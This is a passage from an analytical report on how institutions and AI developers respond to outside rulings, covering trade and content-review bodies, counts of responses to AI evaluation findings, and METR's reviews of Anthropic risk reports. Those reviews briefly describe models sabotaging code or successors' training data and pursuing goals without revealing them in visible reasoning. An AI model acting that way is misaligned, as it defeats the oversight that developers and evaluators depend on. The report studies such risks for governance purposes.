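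A country that loses a WTO dispute can now stop the panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The European Union, which wants the Appellate Body back, has itself appealed a ruling in Indonesia's favour, according to Third World Network. Some members have avoided the problem by agreeing to send appeals to arbitration instead. Colombia lost a case about frozen fries under that arrangement, and later said that it had removed the parts of its measure that broke the rules (SUFE, *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*).

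Governments did not always comply with rulings even when the Appellate Body was working. In November 2026 the United States was still presenting progress reports on a steel case it lost to Japan in 2001.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions issued its first rulings in January 2021. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other original members, while trustees make the formal appointments. Meta funds the Board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back, which makes it harder to punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling. But Meta does not have to add more, so a Board that wants to survive still has a reason not to offend it too much.

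Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to hear their case, and Meta can refer cases too. If the Board rules that a post should come down or go back up, Meta cannot appeal and has promised to comply within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta doesn't have to adopt but must respond to publicly, normally within 60 days.

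In 2023 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it was required to, but declined to suspend the accounts. Because the recommendation was not binding, Meta kept control of the decision that could have damaged its relations with the Cambodian government.

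Meta has generally carried out the Board's case rulings. Its record on the Board's recommendations is more mixed, although by the Board's count in 2025 Meta had implemented or made progress on about three quarters of more than 300. That figure combines finished and unfinished changes and counts a small clarification as much as a major reform. The Board also chooses a tiny share of the cases users send it, and Meta often reverses its original decision once it learns the Board is considering a case. A high compliance rate on the remaining cases is therefore weak evidence about the millions of decisions nobody reviews.

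Meta has also kept the power to change the rules the Board applies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its policy on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, but could not reverse them. The equivalent in the 20% case would be a developer obeying every verdict that applies the threshold, then raising the threshold to 40%.

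### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to settle the factual parts of public controversies about science. He worried that scientists who advised the government mixed their technical judgements with their political views. In the version that a federal task force developed in the 1970s, expert advocates for each side would state the facts they considered important and challenge each other's claims. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the result, would hear arguments on whatever remained in dispute. The panel would publish its view of the facts but make no recommendation, leaving elected officials to decide what to do.

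The proposal had the advantage of keeping scientists out of decisions for which they had no special authority. It also resembled the adversary trials in Thibaut and Walker's experiments, since each side would have its own advocate. The losing side would not have to do anything, at least until a government acted on the findings.

Minnesota came close to trying a science court in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one to examine the evidence in a dispute over a power line. Two electricity cooperatives wanted to run the high-voltage line from a coal-fired power station in North Dakota across Minnesota farmland to the Minneapolis area. Farmers along the route protested, partly because they feared for their health.

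The opponents would not accept a court that dealt only with health and safety. They also wanted to know whether the state needed the line, why it had to cross their farms, and why the law let the cooperatives take land from unwilling owners. A panel of scientists could have found the line safe without answering any of these questions, and that finding would have made the remaining objections look selfish or ignorant. The court never sat, and the cooperatives built the line. Opponents later brought down more than a dozen of its towers.

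Kantrowitz's critics raised the related objection that choosing which factual questions to ask is not itself a factual decision. An inquiry into the line's health effects puts the burden on the farmers to show harm, whereas an inquiry into the need for the line puts the burden on the cooperatives. In AI, asking whether a model succeeds at more than 20% of dangerous tasks similarly assumes that 20% is the right threshold. People who had no say in choosing that threshold may reject the whole evaluation, however good the testing is.

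### Finality, mandate, cost and exit

| Body | Can the loser reopen the ruling? | What the body may decide | What complying usually costs | How the loser can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction adjudicator | Yes, after complying | The dispute that one side refers | A payment that a later ruling can reverse | Almost no way out |
| NTSB | Yes, by petition | Causes of accidents, and advice | Anything from a new manual to a new regulation | Decline the advice |
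| WTO Appellate Body, before 2019 | No | Questions of law | A change to national policy | Block appointments |
| Oversight Board | No, for single posts | Meta's decisions about content | Removing or restoring a post | Change the policy |
| Science court (proposed) | Not settled | Scientific facts | Nothing directly | Refuse to take part |

Construction adjudication suggests that losers may comply more readily when a ruling is not final. Its decisions are provisional, so a company can comply without giving up its case, and most then seem to let the matter drop. The Appellate Body's rulings were final, and WTO members could override its reading of the rules only by a three-quarters vote. A government that thought the Appellate Body had gone badly wrong had few ways to correct the error other than attacking the institution.

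A narrow mandate helps only if it covers what the loser is disputing. Builders mostly argue about money, and an adjudicator can order a payment. The science court would have heard only one of the Minnesota farmers' several grievances. A body that rules only on measurements would likewise not help a developer whose real objection is to the 20% threshold.

It is hard to separate the effect of how burdensome a ruling is from the effect of whether it is binding. Meta obeys rulings about single posts and sometimes refuses broader recommendations, but the rulings are both less burdensome and binding, so either difference could explain its behaviour. It probably agreed to be bound on single posts because complying would be easy. The NTSB's record is a little more informative, since all its recommendations are voluntary, and the lock ring case at least fits the idea that burden matters. An AI verdict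 that delays a major model would be at the most burdensome end of this range, where the record of compliance is worst.

A builder is also much less able to escape a verdict than the other losing parties. If it doesn't pay, the Technology and Construction Court will order it to, and the builder cannot abolish that court. The United States could disable the Appellate Body without leaving the WTO, because appointments needed its consent. Developers that choose and pay their own evaluators and control the evaluators' access to models are closer to the position of the United States than to the builder's. They could decline to renew an evaluator's contract instead of openly defying its verdict.

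These bodies are a poor sample of all attempts to settle factual disputes, because the attempts that failed usually left no statistics. The science court has no compliance rate, and an arbitration scheme that nobody used may not have left even a report. The surviving bodies may also have lasted partly by avoiding cases they would have lost, as in Carrubba and Gabel's model of courts that cannot enforce their rulings. The success of construction adjudication therefore shows that companies can get used to obeying decisions they dispute, but not how likely a new body is to achieve this.

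## Counts and surveys of how AI findings are received

Since 2023, AI evaluators have published enough findings for researchers to count how companies responded, though their record is shorter than that of Britain's construction adjudicators. Other researchers have interviewed auditors and polled the public, but hardly any seem to have questioned the people who work for the developers.

### The Belfer Center's count

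The most direct evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. Casper also led the 2024 paper arguing that auditors need more than black-box access. They collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

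Of these, the researchers classified 211 as adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own safety frameworks, the public documents in which developers say which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

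The researchers looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. To count, the company had to document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it. The response also had to be proportionate. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings (86.0%) and found one for the other 25.

To see what the definition includes, suppose an evaluator reports that a certain kind of prompt gets a model to help with a cyberattack.

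| What the company does | Counts as a response? | Acted on the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the prompts and credits the report | Yes | Yes |
| Announces the block without mentioning the report | No | Yes |
| Blocks the prompts and tells nobody | No | Yes |
| Credits the report and adds a warning to the user guide | Probably not, since a warning would hardly stop an attacker | Barely |
| Thanks the evaluator and says it takes safety seriously | No | No |
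| Publishes a rebuttal and changes nothing | No | No |

Requiring attribution excludes some real fixes, but it is justified because companies change their models all the time. A safeguard that appears a month after a report may have nothing to do with the report.

Judging hazards by the developers' own frameworks also makes sense, because a company can't easily complain that an outsider invented the danger. But companies can rewrite their frameworks. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. If a company dropped a danger from its framework, a count based on the new version would leave out findings about that danger, and the company's response rate might improve.

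Whether a response is proportionate is a matter of judgement, so other researchers might have coded some cases differently. This probably doesn't change the result much. If the four researchers had wrongly rejected 20 adequate responses, the share of cases without an adequate response would still be about 75%.

### What silence can mean

The 154 findings cannot all be counted as refusals. Suppose the evaluator in the 20% case publishes its score of 26 and the developer never mentions it. The developer may have decided that its own 14% was right, or the report may have gone to an employee who was too busy to read it. The developer may also have added a safeguard privately, to avoid telling customers and their lawyers that the model had been dangerous, or announced the safeguard as its own idea. None of these would count as a response, although the developer acted in the last two.

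Companies could have acted on more than half of the 179 findings only if they acted on at least 65 of the 154, or about 42%, without saying so or without giving credit. That isn't impossible, since a company can have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet about a fix, but it also has reasons to advertise one.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, gives some support to the charitable reading. It also relied on public documents, and it concluded that it had probably underestimated what companies do. Its researchers had tried to avoid this, including by emailing the companies to check that the documents were the right ones. But the study also warns that a company that publicly acknowledges a risk may not have done anything effective about it. The same caution applies to the 25 responses in the Belfer Center study, because a company can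 document a new safeguard that doesn't work.

A few of the findings may have gone unanswered because they were recent. The study appeared on 18 November 2026, so companies had less than four months to respond to a finding from August, and some fixes take longer. A company may also have addressed several findings with one fix but credited only one of them.

The count also leaves out unpublished findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an evaluator's agreement could let the developer keep adverse findings from the public. Including such findings could raise or lower the response rate, since a developer might withhold a finding to ignore it or to fix the problem without embarrassment.

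A larger problem is that most of this evidence concerns findings, not verdicts, so a company that ignored a finding had usually not defied anyone. The definition of a response also leaves out whether the company agreed with the finding. A company that credits a researcher with discovering a hole in its safeguards probably believes the hole existed. All 25 responses may therefore have come from companies that agreed, in which case they provide no evidence about whether companies accept verdicts they dispute.

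The count is also not enough to determine whether fair procedure or a good record does more to get a response. One could compare findings from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, but splitting 25 responses three ways would leave about eight in each group, so few that a handful of cases could reverse the groups' ranking.

The study is much better evidence that outsiders usually can't tell from the public record whether a company has acted. This is a problem for anyone who hopes reputation will keep developers in line. The medieval judges in Milgrom and colleagues' model could tell a merchant whether a trader had an unpaid judgment, but a customer who looks up an AI developer often couldn't tell whether it had ignored a finding or quietly fixed the problem.

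Repeating the original tests would help show whether a hazard remains. If an attack that worked in March fails on the same model in September, something has changed, whether or not the company announced it. But a retest can't show that the report caused the change.

Governments have added little pressure. The four researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. A duty to reply, like the one the US Secretary of Transportation has towards the NTSB, would require a company to give its reasons, which would help distinguish findings it rejected from findings it ignored.

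### Which evaluations developers cite

Developers publish a system card with many new models, describing the tests behind the release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards to whoever carried them out. It found that 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and in some cases the developer helped fund the organisation evaluating it.

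Developers can cite an evaluation without acting on it. They also choose what goes into their system cards, where a favourable outside result is more useful to them than an unfavourable one. Still, the count suggests that outsiders supply a minor part of the evidence developers present when they release a model, so when an outside finding contradicts the rest, the developer may have a lot of its own data on the other side.

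### What auditors in New York reported

New York City's Local Law 144 gives an idea of what happens when a law requires an audit without turning the result into a verdict. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated tools to help choose job candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the law with the American institute Data & Society between June 2023 and January 2024.

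The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it moves 50% of men and 30% of women to the next stage, the impact ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. American employers conventionally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, because it attracts extra attention from regulators. But Local Law 144 didn't require anyone to correct or remove the tool, so an employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using it.

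*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reported that the researchers could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. This count can't be converted into a compliance rate because it is unclear how many employers the law covered. The law applied only to tools that "substantially assist" or replace human discretion in hiring, and an employer could read those words narrowly to avoid an audit. One interviewee blamed "quite heavy" lobbying by large employment companies for reducing the law's scope.

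Lawmakers had also shifted responsibility for commissioning audits from the companies that make the tools to the employers that use them, so an employer with a bad result may have been unable to fix the tool. Auditors complained most about the difficulty of getting the data they needed, a common complaint among people who evaluate frontier models too.

The interviews found some benefits. The law gave auditors a standard test, and auditors said it had led some companies to adopt broader responsible-AI practices. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones.

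The sample was small. Groves reports it as 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another. The interviewees offered audits or knew how the city had drafted the law, so they could describe how their clients behaved but not reliably explain why other employers stayed away. Some also sold services that stricter audit laws would make more valuable. Their account of the law's gaps is still credible, because anyone can check in the law's text that it doesn't require an employer to fix a biased tool.

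### The Virginia survey

In April 2026 the Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations would be feasible and useful in the state. It also asked what a scheme would cost and, if the study favoured one, whether the state could license the organisations. Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones, of Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI, prepared a report for the state commission in charge, and their work included a survey.

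According to Kalkar and colleagues, respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, meaning those where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight was too weak. Respondents thought combining IVOs with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone. They rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification.

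That last result somewhat favours outcomes, since people want experts mainly because experts are more likely to be right, but it isn't strong evidence. Kalkar and colleagues do not say how many people responded, who they were, or what other conditions they could have chosen. If the list did not include a fair hearing or an appeal, respondents could not have chosen either. They were also judging what would make verification credible, which is easier than deciding whether to obey an IVO that has just ruled against your own product.

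### Whom the public trusts

The non-profit Fathom promotes IVOs and has polled Americans about them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, from December 2025, reports that 67% had a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one. Kalkar and colleagues report from the same research that 70% thought IVOs were "an important first step" for AI safety governance, and 56% would entrust "independent subject matter experts" with developing guardrails.

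Philanthropists fund Fathom, which says it accepts no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers. But it has a policy to promote, and Fathom (2026) called the law behind Virginia's study "landmark" legislation when the governor signed it. Its summary of the poll, which also drew on focus groups, gives neither the sample size nor the question wording. The wording matters because few people probably had a settled view of IVOs before a pollster described them. Fathom describes an IVO as independent and expert-led, qualities few people would dislike.

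Fathom describes the scheme as voluntary, with companies seeking verification to show that they meet a higher standard, so people who approve of it may not approve of a body that can stop a release. A Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 comes closer to measuring support for such a body. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, 86% of Americans favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. The question mentioned a drawback, but the respondents would not have lost sales themselves.

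Fathom's *New Poll*, a press release about a later national survey, concedes that standard polls tend to find "easy agreement on abstract principles", which fairly describes the earlier results too. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether a medical AI model should stay off the market when an outside evaluator calls it dangerous but its developer's own tests indicate that it is safe.

If 56% of Americans want experts to develop the guardrails, they are more willing to delegate than the British parliamentary committee which held that government must decide what risks society accepts. But respondents probably understood "guardrails" in different ways, some as technical safeguards and others as the rules themselves, including where to set a threshold.

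Broad public support could encourage a legislature to give IVOs authority, and a developer might then find it more embarrassing to defy them. But the polls measure what the public thinks of the evaluators, not whether the companies that would have to comply see them as legitimate.

### What developers' own staff think

No published survey appears to have asked the staff of AI developers whether they would accept an outside verdict they believed was wrong. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith et al., 2026), one of the closest, surveyed about 400 people in several countries on what they need to know about generative AI. The respondents included 94 "builders", meaning people with experience in technical AI development or AI product management. The researchers recruited through an online survey platform and their own professional networks, so many of the builders may never have worked on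 a frontier model.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) included interviews with ten people about how organisations test AI for its effects on society. Five of them worked at for-profit companies, designing or evaluating models. The interviewers did not ask about disputed verdicts, and five people are too few to represent the industry.

Official statements show how developers describe outside testing, though they are a poor substitute for a survey. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading developers, describes how the forum's members arrange such assessments "where appropriate", and says these may help to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about a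 model's abilities and safeguards.

A developer can weigh additional evidence against its own results and still release the model, which an adverse verdict in Raz's sense would rule out.

A useful staff survey would have to separate the people who run tests from the executives who approve releases, since their answers may differ and the executives' answers matter more. It should also ask about actual cases, such as the last time an outside finding contradicted an internal one and what the company did next. Employees would need anonymity to answer honestly, but that is hard to guarantee when only a few people at each company took part in the decision.

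## The 2025–2026 disagreements between METR and Anthropic, and the terms of publication

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed parts of four risk reports in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The exchanges show in detail how a developer responds to an outside evaluator. Most of the disagreements were about how well Anthropic had argued its case. In November 2026, METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

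### The first three reviews

Anthropic's first report, from 2025, was about sabotage, which it defined as a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in code or tamper with its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

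METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found the second argument overconfident. Anthropic relied partly on the reasoning the model writes out as it works, where a plot should be visible. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing about it. METR considered this unlikely in such a limited model, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

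METR had some smaller objections too. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 past its safeguards as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, and METR thought this was barely evidence at all. METR also suggested that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that took a vote over 1,000 attempts. It didn't think this would make Opus 4 a sabotage threat, but as in the 20% case, the result depended on how hard the tester tried.

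Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. METR credited Anthropic with addressing many of them, though METR may have withdrawn some itself.

The next report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the 11 February version generally clear, but said that more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed that too, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match it. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. Without the earlier review, readers would have seen only a report already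 revised to address METR's objections, and might have thought that METR had found little to criticise.

METR's third review, in May 2026, was harsher. It covered automated research and development (R&D), meaning AI systems doing research that people used to do. Anthropic had argued in February that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model automating R&D was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR reached that conclusion in the updated version of the review, which it expected to cover the changes Anthropic was about to make to the public report (METR, 2026), so it remained unconvinced even after Anthropic had responded.

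A badly supported conclusion can still be true, so Anthropic could have accepted METR's criticism and still believed that the risk was very low. It would have needed only to write a better argument. That makes the May finding much easier to accept than one that requires a developer to hold back a model.

Anthropic may also have raised its rating. METR described the February conclusion as "very low", but a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the August rating for automated R&D as staying at "low". If both are right, the change came between the original February report and August. METR's review may be the reason, but neither source makes the connection.

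### The August report and the factor of two

The August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. According to the same blog post, Anthropic was noticeably less confident than before in its rating of the risk from automated R&D, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to cross the early-warning threshold for automated R&D in Anthropic's safety policy. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to help double the pace at which the company's models improve. This second route requires that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to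 even more acceleration.

The public version of the August report said AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less certain. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than two was plausible.

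In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said Anthropic had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times for one leading indicator in the private report. Brinsa says METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

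The disagreement was fairly narrow. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR had also taken the 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Its main complaint was that the public report presented a very close call as a plain "not yet". Anthropic's statement was literally true if the right figure was 1.97, but it would have misled readers about how near the threshold was.

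### How much the measurements could settle

On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

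METR's main published measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
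| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval includes the threshold of 2, just as both intervals in the invented case included the 20% line. Read as a rough guide to probability, the interval implies about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, so "plausible" and "probably not" are both fair descriptions.

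METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The two explanations have opposite implications for Anthropic, and running more tests would not necessarily show which is right.

Estimates of the acceleration also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An outsider working only from released models would therefore have underestimated the acceleration, even with careful analysis.

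The parties also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic expressed a similar view in its August report. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI, but thought its models had since been a key reason the faster trend continued.

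### What counts as doubling

Even with perfect data, METR and Anthropic could have disagreed about the threshold because its meaning depends on the period used for comparison. Zinner reports that the policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, and with what the company would have expected without such help. METR's published estimate uses an average from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year on average, but by 13 points a year during its fastest stretch, for reasons unrelated to AI. A current pace of 20 points a year would be twice the average but only about 1.5 times the pace of the fastest stretch. The result would then depend on whether that stretch lasted long enough to count as "extended".

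It is also easy to confuse faster progress with more productive researchers. Anthropic's policy says that doubling one is "not the same idea" as doubling the other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the difference by separating two sources of progress: more computing power for training, and better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For example, if each source used to contribute 1 unit a year, and computing power still contributes 1, methods must contribute 3 to double the total from 2 to 4.

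Better methods, in turn, depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. These figures are very uncertain. On the same assumptions, if the two sources of progress contribute equally at first, doubling the researchers' output would raise overall progress by only about 20%. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had doubled its researchers' output while still being far from the threshold.

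Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. Cotra was giving a personal opinion, and did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. This view goes further than METR's review but concerns a later date, so the two are compatible.

METR's review and Anthropic's public report also seem to have differed over how much certainty is needed. Waiting until a doubling is nearly certain would defeat the purpose of an early warning, which is a good reason to treat a 40% chance as important. But if a company announced the threshold at every plausible sign, people might soon stop taking the announcement seriously. The policy partly deals with this by letting Anthropic act when it either observes or expects a doubling, so it does not have to wait for test scores to catch up with its research. However, acting on an expected doubling means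 relying on forecasts, which are even harder for outsiders to check than past scores.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it gave its views on the threshold in the prospectus it filed with American regulators. According to Zinner, the amended version of 2 November, three days before METR published, said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. In a second amendment to the prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

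Within five days of METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold METR thought it might already have crossed. But the company based this on its expectations and did not concede that it had crossed the threshold by July. Its statement of 2 November suggests that it was already moving towards the decision before the review came out. METR's staff had been at the company since August, though, so Anthropic may have known METR's view well before the public did.

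Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. According to Zinner, the company planned at that stage to record all critical AI development activity, do ambitious security research and test its models more systematically for dangerous goals. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the amended prospectus, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

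On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger sacrifice in an essay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to other work, including alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the announcement more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

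These steps fit METR's concerns, and the 14-day wait bears directly on AI systems improving their successors. But Rojas reports that Amodei said he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard of safety, and that he denied responding to any particular incident. In a letter to the British parliamentary committee on business and science (White, 2026), Anthropic called METR's findings serious and said it had begun taking voluntary steps, but did not credit METR with any of them. Amodei had been calling for companies to "pace the frontier" since September. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic acted after METR's review, but no public evidence that the review caused it to act. The delay would not count under the Belfer Center's rules, which required a company to attribute its response.

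The case is also a poor test of whether a developer will accept a verdict it believes is wrong. METR could not make Anthropic do anything, and Anthropic itself decided whether it had met its threshold. By December, White was writing that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about the pace of its research. In the earlier reviews, METR mostly asked for better arguments, which Anthropic could supply without changing its view of the risk. No one has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR told it to hold back a model the company was confident was safe.

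### Who could change or withhold a review

METR worked under different terms at different times, and those terms affect how much a reader can infer from what it published. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut from its own report. METR considered how much the company had cut, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR decided the cuts were justified but asked for a summary of the hidden information about differences between models, and Anthropic added some details in response.

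The terms in autumn 2026 concerned METR's own writing.

| Publication | Anthropic's rights | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the summary | METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions |
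| Review and assessment on automated R&D, November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, and on what it knew from earlier work. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR approved the final summary, so Anthropic could not add statements that METR rejected, but readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic suggested.

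The October review covered another part of the August report, on models pursuing their own goals in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes, mostly to wording. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

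A veto is a problem even if the developer never uses it, because readers cannot tell whether any reviews were blocked. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, six favourable and four unfavourable, and the developer blocks three of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees seven honest reviews, six of them favourable, and each could include a true statement that the developer had changed nothing in it. No evidence suggests that Anthropic has blocked a METR review, but the statement in the October review covers only that review.

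In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is better than a veto, because the developer cannot hide an unwelcome conclusion. But it can still hide most of the reasons for that conclusion, since most of the useful information about a company's research is non-public.

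OpenAI's embedded assessments raise the same question. Outsiders who work inside a company can see more, but the public benefits only from what they are allowed to disclose. A developer that can end an assessment before publication may not need a formal veto. Granting access also doesn't commit a company to act on what assessors find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

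### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

In November, readers had to take some claims on trust more than others. They could see METR's estimate of 1.9 and some of the choices behind it. But Cotra notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for believing AI was the main cause of the continuing acceleration, and the threshold depends on the cause as well as the speed. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

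Readers have to rely on METR for those claims, and there are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and in May it had publicly called one of the company's arguments inadequate. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for it. However, METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, and might not get it if it embarrassed the company too badly.

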